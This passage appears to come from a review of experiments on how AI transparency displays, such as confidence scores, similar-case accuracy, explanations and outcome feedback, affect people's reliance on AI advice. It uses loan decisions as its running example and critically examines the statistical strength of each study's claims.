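Still, an overall figure is better than none for someone with no other evidence. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Lu and Yin which found that people who learn little about an AI's performance often judge its reliability by how much it agrees with them. A lender who is frequently wrong would then distrust a reliable AI.

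### Which cases count as similar?

Narrower groups are more relevant to the applicant but contain fewer past cases. With 200 self-employed borrowers, the adviser's true accuracy probably lies between 55% and 68%. If the bank narrows the group to 20 self-employed builders and finds that the adviser was right about 12 of them, the true figure could be from about 39% to 78%. A screen that shows "60%" for the builders would look more precise than the evidence allows.

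The designer also has to find groups in which the adviser's accuracy really differs. Sorting applicants by employment may show where the adviser is weak, but any differences by month of birth would just be noise.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) used a program to find the groups. They trained a random forest on 70% of the 196,665 Californians in 2018 survey data to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. The forest predicted correctly for 80% of the remaining people. They then trained a single decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions, to predict whether the forest had been right about each person.

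The forest predicted correctly for 90% of the people in its own training data, so a tree that always predicted "right" would have scored 90% and been useless. To prevent this, the researchers gave the tree equal numbers of the forest's correct and incorrect predictions. Guessing would then score 50%, and the best tree they could train scored 66%.

Each final branch of the tree held a group of similar people. The researchers calculated how often the forest was right for each group and displayed that figure, such as 82.5%, as the AI's accuracy for similar individuals. They considered showing the tree itself but decided that its 517 nodes could overwhelm people.

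A tree that is 66% accurate separates good predictions from bad ones only moderately. If it recognizes 66% of the forest's errors and 66% of its correct predictions, the forest would be right for 67% of the new people whose predictions the tree flags as doubtful and for 89% of the others. Even a flagged prediction is usually right, so a person should override it only if their own judgement in such cases is right more than two thirds of the time.

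A bank that copies this method should calculate the group figures from applicants the model didn't train on. Otherwise the figures might average 90% for a model that is right 80% of the time.

### Forty income predictions

Behzad and colleagues then tested the display on 272 US adults recruited online. Participants read a table of facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether the person earned more than $80,000. They made 10 practice decisions and 40 that counted towards a bonus of up to $4. After every decision they learned whether they had been right. The AI was right in 8 of the 10 practice cases and 32 of the other 40.

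One group worked without the AI and four groups saw its predictions, with about 55 people in each. Of those four, one saw only the predictions, one was also told beforehand that the AI was right 80% of the time, one also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and one also saw its accuracy on similar people next to its overall accuracy of 80%.

| Display | Mean score | Difference from no AI | Difference from answer only |
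|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | −1.0 |
| Answer only | 79.0% | +1.0 | – |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| Answer and similar-case accuracy | 81.5% | +3.5 | +2.5 |

Only the confidence and similar-case groups did reliably better than the group without AI. The researchers collected the no-AI group's data separately instead of randomly assigning people to it along with the other groups, which weakens this comparison.

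The evidence is weaker when the displays are compared with the answer alone, which is the comparison that isolates the display's effect. Each difference in the table has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The advantage of showing confidence is about two standard errors, which is borderline. The advantage of showing similar-case accuracy is about one and a half, which could easily be chance. Similar-case accuracy also beat the overall figure by only 1.9 points, or about one standard error.

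Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%. On average, people who saw only the answer, or the answer with the overall figure, scored slightly lower than the AI by itself, and the other two groups scored slightly higher.

In this experiment, telling participants that the AI was 80% accurate overall had little chance of helping, because even those who saw only its answers could work out its accuracy from the feedback. The figure might be more useful to lenders, who wait years for outcomes.

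### When the AI was wrong but looked reliable

Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors in the main task so that the figures on the screen would be a useful warning for only half of them. In four, both the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases were below 80%. In the other four, both were above 80%, so the wrong answers looked reliable.

The researchers estimated how each display changed the odds that people would follow the AI, compared with seeing the answer alone. A value of 2 means that the odds doubled:

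| Display | AI right | AI wrong, figure high | AI wrong, figure low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Confidence | 2.06 | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Similar-case accuracy | 2.23 | 1.88 | 0.55 |

(People in the overall-accuracy group saw 80% throughout, so for them the last two columns only distinguish two sets of errors.)

The overall figure raised the odds by about a third in every column, but the increase was statistically significant only when the AI was right. We would expect this from a number that never changes, since it makes people more willing to accept advice without helping them choose which advice to accept.

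Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who also saw confidence or similar-case accuracy accepted more correct advice and rejected more of the errors that came with a low figure, but they also accepted more of the errors that came with a high one. For a participant of average age and practice score, the estimates imply that acceptance of errors with a high figure rose from about 84% with the answer alone to 94% with confidence and 91% with similar-case accuracy. Acceptance of errors with a low figure fell from about 62% to around half in both groups.

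The gap between 94% and 91% is not statistically reliable and is based on four errors per participant. Behzad and colleagues nevertheless suggest that showing similar-case accuracy led to slightly better-calibrated trust than showing confidence. However, the confidence group scored a point higher on average, though that difference isn't reliable either.

More participants wouldn't have settled whether similar-case accuracy or confidence is better at exposing errors. The researchers chose cases in which both figures were on the same side of 80%, so the experiment contained no error that similar-case accuracy revealed but confidence didn't. A separate record of past mistakes would be most valuable for catching such errors, for example when a model is 95% confident about every member of a group it has often misjudged.

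### Stronger claims in a medical journal

A year later, the researchers and a clinician used the same experiment in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), an article advising hospitals. Several claims in its abstract go beyond the data.

The abstract states that giving a system's overall accuracy "did not improve decisions at all". The experiment found no reliable improvement, but its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 4 compared with giving the AI's answer alone. The abstract also says that showing the system's performance on similar cases did help. This improved decisions compared with having no AI, but not reliably compared with having the AI's answer alone, and showing confidence produced a higher average score.

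The abstract also describes the similar-case figure as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The published estimates contradict this if "valuable" means that the figure helped people resist the error. In those cases, the odds of following the AI were 88% higher with the figure than with the answer alone. The figure did better only when compared with showing the AI's confidence, and that difference could be due to chance.

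Gurney and colleagues note that participants decided better without reporting a better understanding of the system, which they take to suggest that calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation. But the experiment did not vary exposure, since every group had the same number of cases and the same feedback, and no participant saw an explanation of where the AI fails. Behzad and colleagues say the similar-case display communicates the AI's awareness of its strengths and weaknesses, but participants saw only a percentage and could not tell which facts about a person had lowered it.

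The data support only the more modest conclusion that figures that vary from case to case influence people more selectively than one overall figure, and that people will make errors by following such a figure when it is wrong. A hospital would also need to test physicians, since the participants here were members of the public guessing incomes.

### Outcomes compared with explanations

People can also gauge an adviser's reliability by seeing results one at a time. Ahn and colleagues compared this outcome feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first judged 12 couples without advice, then saw an AI's prediction for each and could revise their estimate. The last ten couples counted.

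Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the model's predictions overall, and others saw a chart of the factors behind its prediction for the particular couple. Half of each group also learned, after each revised estimate, whether the couple had gone on a second date. The model was about 79% accurate on new couples.

Feedback made people give the AI's advice more weight, by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The effects of explanations were between 0.09 and 0.15, and only one of the four was statistically significant. Neither feedback nor explanations improved accuracy much. Feedback reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, but the second reduction was not statistically reliable. Explanations had no detectable effect on errors in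 either experiment.

Ahn and colleagues attribute the gap between trust and accuracy to more extreme reactions. If a person first says 40% and the AI says 60%, a final answer of 75% overshoots the advice and one of 30% contradicts it. Feedback raised the share of answers that overshot from 8.5% to 21.3% and the share that contradicted the AI from 3.2% to 6.6%. People tended to contradict the AI after following advice that turned out worse than their own first estimate.

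Contradicting an adviser because of one bad result is usually a mistake, but overshooting is harder to judge. Ahn and colleagues measured the distance between the final estimate and the outcome, scored as either 0% or 100%. If a couple has a 70% chance, answering 70% gives an average error of 42 points and answering 100% gives 30, so exaggerated estimates do better on this measure. The bonus used squared error, under which 70% is the best answer. In the experiments, the benefit of the advice kept growing up to a weight of about 2, which is well into overshooting. The researchers also analysed squared error as a check, but their main measure makes it hard to call all overshooting excessive trust.

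The experiments show that seeing an AI's results persuades people to use it more than seeing its reasons does. No participant saw a summary such as "right on 79% of past couples", so the experiments don't show what effect one would have had.

### Describing strengths and weaknesses

A description of when the system fails can show lenders what to do about a doubtful recommendation, while a percentage for similar cases shows only how much to doubt it. If lenders know that the system often fails when a self-employed applicant's tax return is missing, they can ask for the return. They can also recognize this weakness in a case the system has misfiled, such as a self-employed applicant recorded as an employee. But lenders have to remember the description and notice when it applies, whereas a percentage appears automatically.

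*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) summarizes research from 2019 which found that people did better with an AI when they accurately understood its strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI's accuracy stayed the same. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) tested whether telling people about a weakness is enough. In two experiments, participants controlled a changing system with an AI's support, and some were told about a specific weakness of the AI, including where it could make errors.

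Participants whose instructions described where the AI fails performed better than people who had the same support without those instructions, particularly when the AI erred. Knowing about the weakness did not lower their trust once they had used the system. Rieger and colleagues call this explainable AI, but the instructions did not explain why the system made a given recommendation.

This is better evidence on catching errors than the income experiment provides, because the benefit was largest when the AI was wrong. It applies most directly to advisers with a weakness that the designer knows about and users can spot. A bank may not know its model's worst weakness, and a description that leaves it out could make lenders less careful about everything the description doesn't mention. The comparison group also received no warning, so a general reminder that the AI makes mistakes might have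 produced part of the benefit.

A lender has to compare the AI's accuracy with their own, and even a perfect description of the AI covers only half of that comparison. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which showing people the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low.

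Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in "The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?", gave people guidance on what humans and the AI are each good at. In their preregistered experiment, showing the model's uncertainty did not improve joint performance or people's understanding of the AI, compared with showing recommendations alone. When the guidance accompanied the uncertainty displays, people were significantly better at correctly relying on their own judgement, and joint performance improved to some extent. These benefits can be attributed only to the combination of guidance and uncertainty displays.

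A bank could apply the same idea by showing that the adviser has been right for 62% of self-employed applicants and its loan officers for 70%. It would have to calculate the officers' figure from predictions they made before seeing the advice, or their record would reflect the adviser's influence.

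## Which type helps most: experiments that compare them

Ranking displays requires experiments that give similar people the same task with different displays. A confidence figure helped pilots with the icing aid, and step-by-step explanations helped radiologists, but those gains can't be used to rank the two displays because the tasks, advisers and people all differed. Several research groups have compared displays on the same task, and their results disagree.

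### Explanations added to a confidence figure

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known comparison. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. Some participants worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions. About 100 people saw each display.

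People judging the beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Highlighting is unlikely to have added more than about 0.6 percentage points. Explanations made no reliable difference to accuracy in the other two tasks either. In all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone.

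Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. This is what would happen if explanations persuaded people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by explaining both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence advice less often, but their decisions were no more accurate. That may be because 18 of the AI's 25 low-confidence answers in each set of reviews were right.

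The confidence figure was hard to improve on. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews it was more confident about. Someone who followed it on those and judged the other 25 alone, with 82% accuracy, would score 0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 82% = 89%, which is what the confidence group scored on beer reviews. An explanation could improve on this only by showing which of the AI's less confident answers were wrong.

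No group in this experiment saw the answer without the confidence figure, so the results don't show how much that figure contributed. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2025) included such a group. Its 112 participants judged whether each of 16 people earned more than $100,000, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. One group saw only the prediction. The second also saw the model's confidence, the third also saw a track record for each income group, and the fourth also saw bar charts of Shapley values.

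Papantonis and Belle conclude that showing the model's confidence was enough to improve accuracy and that explanations added understanding. The evidence for the first conclusion is weak. Every group except the one shown only the prediction ended significantly above the model's 75% accuracy, but the prediction-only group improved most over its own first answers. The groups given the most information started out more accurate. With about 28 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more.

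The evidence on understanding is clearer. When asked which fact had most influenced the model's prediction about a particular person, 64% of those with bar charts answered correctly, while nobody in the other groups did. Those with bar charts were also better at guessing what the model would predict for someone new. But they were no better at spotting its errors, which is what a lender most needs to do.

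The track record in this experiment also shows how easily such a figure can mislead. It gave the model's recall, the share of people in each income group whom the model identified correctly, which was 91% for people earning less than $100,000 and much lower for those earning more. When participants were unsure and the model was confident, 89% of those who saw these figures switched to a prediction of "less", compared with 60% of those who saw only the model's confidence. For predictions of "more", the shares were 41% and 57%.

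Papantonis and Belle describe the 91% as the model's success rate when it predicts "less", which is what a lender needs to know. But the 91% is recall, the share of people earning less than $100,000 whom the model correctly identifies. Suppose that 100 people earn less than $100,000 and 100 earn more, and that the model identifies 91 of the first group and 59 of the second, so it is 75% accurate. It would predict "less" for 91 + 41 = 132 people and be right about 69% of them, and predict "more" for 59 + 9 = 68 people and be right about 87%. A user who trusted "less" because of the 91% would be favouring the less reliable prediction.

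### Reasoning and confidence varied separately

Tatasciore and colleagues tested showing reasoning and confidence separately and together. Their 131 students each made 200 choices between two unmanned vehicles, with advice that was right 75% of the time. For half the choices, a basic display showed the recommended vehicle and how much weight the system gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, a fuller display also showed how the system had scored each vehicle, which conditions it had taken into account, such as rain, and their predicted effects on the mission. About half the students also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident.

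The last column below combines the first two with the system's accuracy:

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | 81.8% |
| Basic and confidence | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | 83.3% |
| Fuller | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | 86.5% |
| Fuller and confidence | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | 86.5% |

The fuller display made students faster and more accurate, and lowered their reported workload. Showing confidence had no reliable overall effect on any of these, with or without the reasoning. In practice trials without advice, students had chosen the right vehicle about 83% of the time, so the basic display seems to have added nothing to their accuracy, while the fuller one added about three percentage points. This comparison is rough because the practice trials came first and students may have improved afterwards.

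Almost all of the gain came from accepting more correct advice. Students rejected wrong advice no more often with the fuller display, even though the error was visible in it. For example, if the system had overlooked the rain, its graph lacked the rain symbol shown on the map. Fuller displays did help people reject wrong plans in the vehicle experiment by Mercado and colleagues, where the facts on the screen were always accurate. The contrast suggests that people readily notice when a sound argument conflicts with their orders, but seldom recheck its facts.

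Students did pay attention to confidence. With the basic display, they accepted 89% of correct advice when the system was highly confident and 85% when it was somewhat confident. But they also rejected only 62% of errors when it was highly confident, compared with 74% when it was somewhat confident, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Students with the basic display made the right choice on only about 86% of the missions where the advice was highly confident. They would have done better to accept all of that advice, which was right 90% of the time. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that graded warnings had helped in earlier experiments where people were doing a second task at the same time. People with less time to check advice may depend more on a confidence label.

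### The same displays on puzzles and on arguments

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues compared similar displays on two different tasks. In the first, 100 students each solved ten visual puzzles by choosing which of eight options was the missing panel in a grid of shapes. One group worked alone, and the other four saw an AI's answer. Of those four, one group each also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, or the AI's probability for each option.

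Students alone were right 24.6% of the time. With the AI, which was right on six of the ten puzzles, they were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, depending on the display, but the four displays did not differ reliably. Students shown probabilities scored highest. Those shown written explanations agreed with 84.2% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 75.8% for those shown probabilities, but corrected only 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5%. The difference in corrected errors could also be due to chance (p = 0.055 across the four displays).

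In this experiment, a difference between two displays could come from the puzzles or the AI model. The written explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the heatmaps and probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network built for such puzzles. The group that saw only answers got half of them from each model. The researchers also selected the puzzles separately for each display, so that each AI would be right on exactly six.

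Students didn't fully use the information in the probabilities. The researchers tested a rule that took the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were more than 10 points apart, and the student's answer otherwise. They calculated that this rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the same students deciding for themselves.

The second task used ten LSAT questions and 80 students. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, explanations and probabilities, and six of its answers were right. The expert explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

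| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Language-model explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone, the strongest result in favour of explanations in this literature. They helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which is what we would expect if students used them to check the answer. Students with these explanations were also more accurate than the AI, which got 60% right. No group answered the questions without AI, so we can't tell whether these students did better than they would have done alone.

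Each display had only 20 students, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The article also reports the same test statistic, 22.30, for accuracy and error recovery, and one is probably a copying error. Follow-up tests support the difference in accuracy. The evidence for the improvement in error recovery is weaker, because each percentage comes from 80 answers. The rise from 27.5% to 47.5% would be about 2.7 standard errors if the answers were independent, but they aren't, because each student gave four.

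The advantage over expert explanations may come from how the two sets were written rather than from the model explaining logic better than experts do. The prompt asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options, and reading about the other options would help a student who doubted the AI's choice. The earlier researchers wrote the "expert" arguments for wrong options themselves, because their preparation book explained only the right ones. They wrote each as a supporting argument in the same tone as the book, which would tend to hide an error.

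### Evidence without a verdict

All of these displays came with the AI's answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) also tested what happens when people see an AI's research but not its conclusion. Participants in this Google DeepMind study judged whether sentences from the company's Gemini chatbot were accurate. A fact-checking AI divided each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed.

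Over 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual participants 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of participants was right 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall.

The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences, with about 72 people in each group and a tenth group that had no help. Three of the groups compare as follows. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row:

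| Help | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results and quotations are action information, because they show what the system looked up and found. They helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but led people to accept many of its errors. A verdict shown with only a confidence score also made people significantly less accurate when the verdict was wrong. Showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor caused this harm.

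Quotations were the only kind of help that was reliably better than no help (p = 0.023), but with nine kinds tested, one result at that level could be due to chance. Quotations were reliably better than only two of the other eight kinds. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a bonus for accuracy, people with quotations scored 72.4% and people without help scored 68.9%, but this difference was not reliable.

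The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table stayed the same, quotations alone would be better for an AI that is less than about 74% accurate, and the full display would be better above that. At the AI's overall accuracy of 87.7%, people would score about 81% with the full display and 77% with quotations. The rates would probably change on easier sentences, but the calculation shows how two sound experiments could rank the same two displays in opposite orders.

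Practice also changed the ranking. In a later round with the same pool of participants, individuals' unaided accuracy across all sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and the full display with confidence now reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 27%.

This also affects the study's main result. Accuracy over all the sentences was 91.3% when people with quotations judged the difficult ones, and 89.3% when people without help did. But in this comparison, only the group with quotations included people who had taken part before. In the later round, people without help who had practised reached 90.3%, so practice may account for about half of the gain.

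*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to questions about facts, long texts, specialist knowledge and deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, participants were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% of the time when they saw the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. The model's own accuracy was about the same, at 37.7%. Participants gained 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the 5.3-point gain could be due to chance. Every participant with help saw the answers and explanations together, so the experiment doesn't show whether the answers or the explanations helped.

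### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the main comparisons, including Behzad and colleagues' comparison of confidence with similar-case accuracy. An arrow shows the change from the simpler display to the fuller one, or from one display to the other.

| Comparison | People per display | AI right | AI wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues: explanation added to confidence | About 100 | Better | Worse in two tasks, better in one | No reliable change |
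| Papantonis and Belle: confidence, track record and explanation added in turn | About 28 | – | – | No clear ranking |
| Tatasciore and colleagues: reasoning and projected outcomes added to basic display | 131 (all saw both) | 85% → 91% | 72% → 73% | 81.8% → 86.5% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues: confidence added to basic display | 64 and 67 | 85% → 87% | 72% → 72% | 81.8% → 83.3%, not reliable |
| Cohen and colleagues, visual puzzles: explanation, heatmap or probabilities added to answer | 20 | Not reliable | Not reliable | All between 53.5% and 60.5%, not reliable |
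| Cohen and colleagues, logic: language-model explanation added to answer | 20 | 62.5% → 89.2% | 27.5% → 47.5% | 48.5% → 72.5% |
| Cohen and colleagues, logic: probabilities added to answer | 20 | 62.5% → 55.0% | 27.5% → 35.0% | 48.5% → 47.0%, not reliable |
| Jain and colleagues: quotations compared with no help | About 72 | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% | 67.3% → 73.3% |
| Jain and colleagues: quotations, reasoning and verdicts compared with no help | About 72 | 71.3% → 86% | 61.5% → about 45% | 67.3% → 69.8%, not reliable |
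| Behzad and colleagues: similar-case accuracy instead of confidence | About 55 | Similar | Similar | 82.5% → 81.5%, not reliable |

No type of transparency helped most in every experiment. Explanations produced the largest gain in the table, but also the largest loss when the AI was wrong, in the fact-checking study. Showing the AI's confidence never reliably improved on showing only its answer in these rows, though the improvement was borderline in the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues. Only two of the experiments tested showing people the AI's track record on particular groups of cases.

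### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (augmentation) but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), so there was no synergy.

Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to these results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on these two features and more on other factors, such as the type of task and how the person and the AI divide the work.

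That advice goes further than the analysis can support. The analysis compares experiments that showed explanations with experiments that didn't, but the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AIs. Differences between experiments, rather than chance, accounted for nearly 98% of the variation in synergy. With that much variation, it would be almost impossible to detect an effect as small as the 0.09 that Haag found by comparing people within the same experiments. The analysis does show that adding reasons or confidence hasn't generally been enough to produce synergy.

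### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict between the two studies disappears when their comparisons are matched. Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with a display of confidence, while Cohen and colleagues compared them with an answer alone. Both used the same expert explanations for LSAT questions, and these explanations did not reliably beat a display of confidence or probabilities in either experiment. The two studies therefore disagree only about explanations written by a language model, which Bansal and colleagues could not test in 2021.

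**Whether people can check the explanation.** An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, and a written explanation uses the same words as the question. A written explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes that the reader must then find in the picture. With written explanations, students recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors on the LSAT questions and 16.2% on the puzzles. Cohen and colleagues suggest that one cause is how easily students could check the explanations, although the models and the quality of their explanations also differed.

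The vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues is a counterexample. Students could check every score against the map, and they took about 11 of the 25 seconds allowed, yet the fuller display didn't help them reject wrong advice. A checkable explanation helps people catch errors only if they check it. The fact-checking results suggest that withholding the verdict may encourage checking, because people then have to read the quotations to reach an answer.

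**How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.** Probabilities failed on the LSAT questions because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-5-mini, whose confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. When they used confidence to choose between the person's answer and the model's, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

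A confidence label that separates correct advice from incorrect advice well doesn't guarantee better decisions. In the vehicle experiment, 20 of every 25 errors came with the lower confidence label. A student who followed the high-confidence advice and decided the rest alone, with 83% accuracy, would have been right about 86.5% of the time. Students with the basic display and confidence reached 83.3%. The label could have helped them, but they still rejected some advice they should have followed.

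**What people know without the AI.** When the AI was wrong, explanations raised accuracy by 5% on book reviews but lowered it on beer reviews and logic questions. Bansal and colleagues found that most people working alone correctly judged the book reviews that the AI got wrong. These obvious errors may have taught participants to be wary, and people who already know the answer can more easily recognize a weak explanation.

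People who know more also need less help. Quotations helped the fact-checkers when they were beginners, but not once they were practised. In the income experiment by Papantonis and Belle, advice mostly improved accuracy when the participant was unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, accuracy fell slightly, and the fall was significant only in the group that saw explanations.

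**How far the AI outperforms the person.** Vaccaro and colleagues found that in experiments where people alone were better than the AI, people working with the AI did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. The experiments in the table roughly fit this pattern. Students choosing vehicles were better than their AI adviser, and with the fuller display they did better than either alone. Students solving visual puzzles were far worse than their AI adviser, and the best group only matched it.

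A large gap in skill also leaves few errors that a display could help people correct. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), combining people and AI helps only if they make different errors and there is a way to exploit the difference. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect choice between the two answers would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to 77.8%.

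The skill gap between people and AI explains more about whether they do well together than about which display people should have. Seeing the AI's reasoning helped students who were better than the AI, while seeing its confidence did not. On the reviews, where people and the AI were equally accurate, showing confidence was enough and explanations added nothing. Nobody measured how the LSAT students, who gained most from explanations, would have done alone.

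## Fitting the display to the case, the person and the chance to learn

After a bank chooses what information its AI adviser will show, it still has to decide whether to show that information for every application or only for some, and before or after the lender has given an answer. It also has to decide whether to adapt the screen to each lender and whether to let lenders find out which advice was right. Researchers have studied these choices less than the displays themselves.

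### Finding out whether the advice was right

Explanations rarely help people tell good advice from bad, perhaps because participants seldom find out which advice was good. Berger, Burton and colleagues examined this idea in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026), using the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or outcome feedback. Only ten of the 74 gave participants the right answers during the main task.

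Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in studies with and without feedback:

| Studies | Effects | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

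When people saw explanations but got no feedback, they did clearly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better, but the interval includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. The proposed reason, that feedback helps people learn when an explanation is a good guide, is plausible. For example, a lender who sees "debt payments take 45% of income" on many files and learns how each loan ended could discover that this is a good guide for employees but a poor one for builders.

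These figures don't show that feedback caused the difference, because none of the studies varied it. Only four of the ten feedback studies included explanations, and one of those was the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which evenly matched people and AI achieved synergy even without explanations. The choice of tasks could therefore explain part of the positive result. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, adjusting for other study features one at a time, and the direction of the results held. But four studies are too few to separate the effect of feedback from the effects of other ways those studies differed from the rest. Ahn and colleagues did vary both feedback and explanations in their speed-dating experiments, and neither improved accuracy much.

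There is better evidence that feedback helps people decide whom to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. In the first four discussions, the chatbot always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong one, or, in some experiments, argued for each half the time. When people got feedback after each conversation, they followed the always-right chatbot on the fifth question 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a perfect record gave the chatbot no advantage. One of the four experiments assigned feedback at random, which makes this causal evidence. However, real advisers are right only some of the time, and a mixed record takes longer to judge.

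Lenders may wait years to learn whether an applicant repaid, but a bank can let them practise on closed files. Thirty files, the typical number in the experiments, would probably be too few. If a fifth of them came from self-employed applicants, for whom the adviser is right 62% of the time, a lender would see six such files and about two of the adviser's errors on them. The bank could include more files from self-employed applicants, provided it told lenders that the mix was unusual.

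The best display for practice may also differ from the best one for work. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practiced with an AI that was 94% accurate. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for that accuracy, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its answers. When participants later worked without the AI, only the first group had become better calibrated. Their calibration error, on a squared scale where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 percentage points in every group.

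The cautious figures seem to have worked mainly by making people less certain in general, rather than by helping them learn which images were difficult. A bank could use such figures to train overconfident lenders who sometimes work alone. Lenders who saw the same figures on a live loan application would have too little reason to follow good advice.

### Thinking first

Of the 370 effects that Berger and colleagues re-analysed, 236 came from setups that showed the AI's output while people were deciding, and 114 from setups that asked people for their own answer first. Immediate advice saves time but can anchor people, keeping their own estimate too close to the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured anchoring among pathology experts, who on average moved about half the distance from their first assessment to the AI's. Anchoring was stronger under time pressure.

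Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people before they accept advice without thinking. Others make people wait for the advice, request it, or answer a question about it. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, note that researchers introduced the answer-first method to encourage critical thinking. They also cite warnings from several studies that the gains may come from people agreeing with the AI more often, including when it is wrong.

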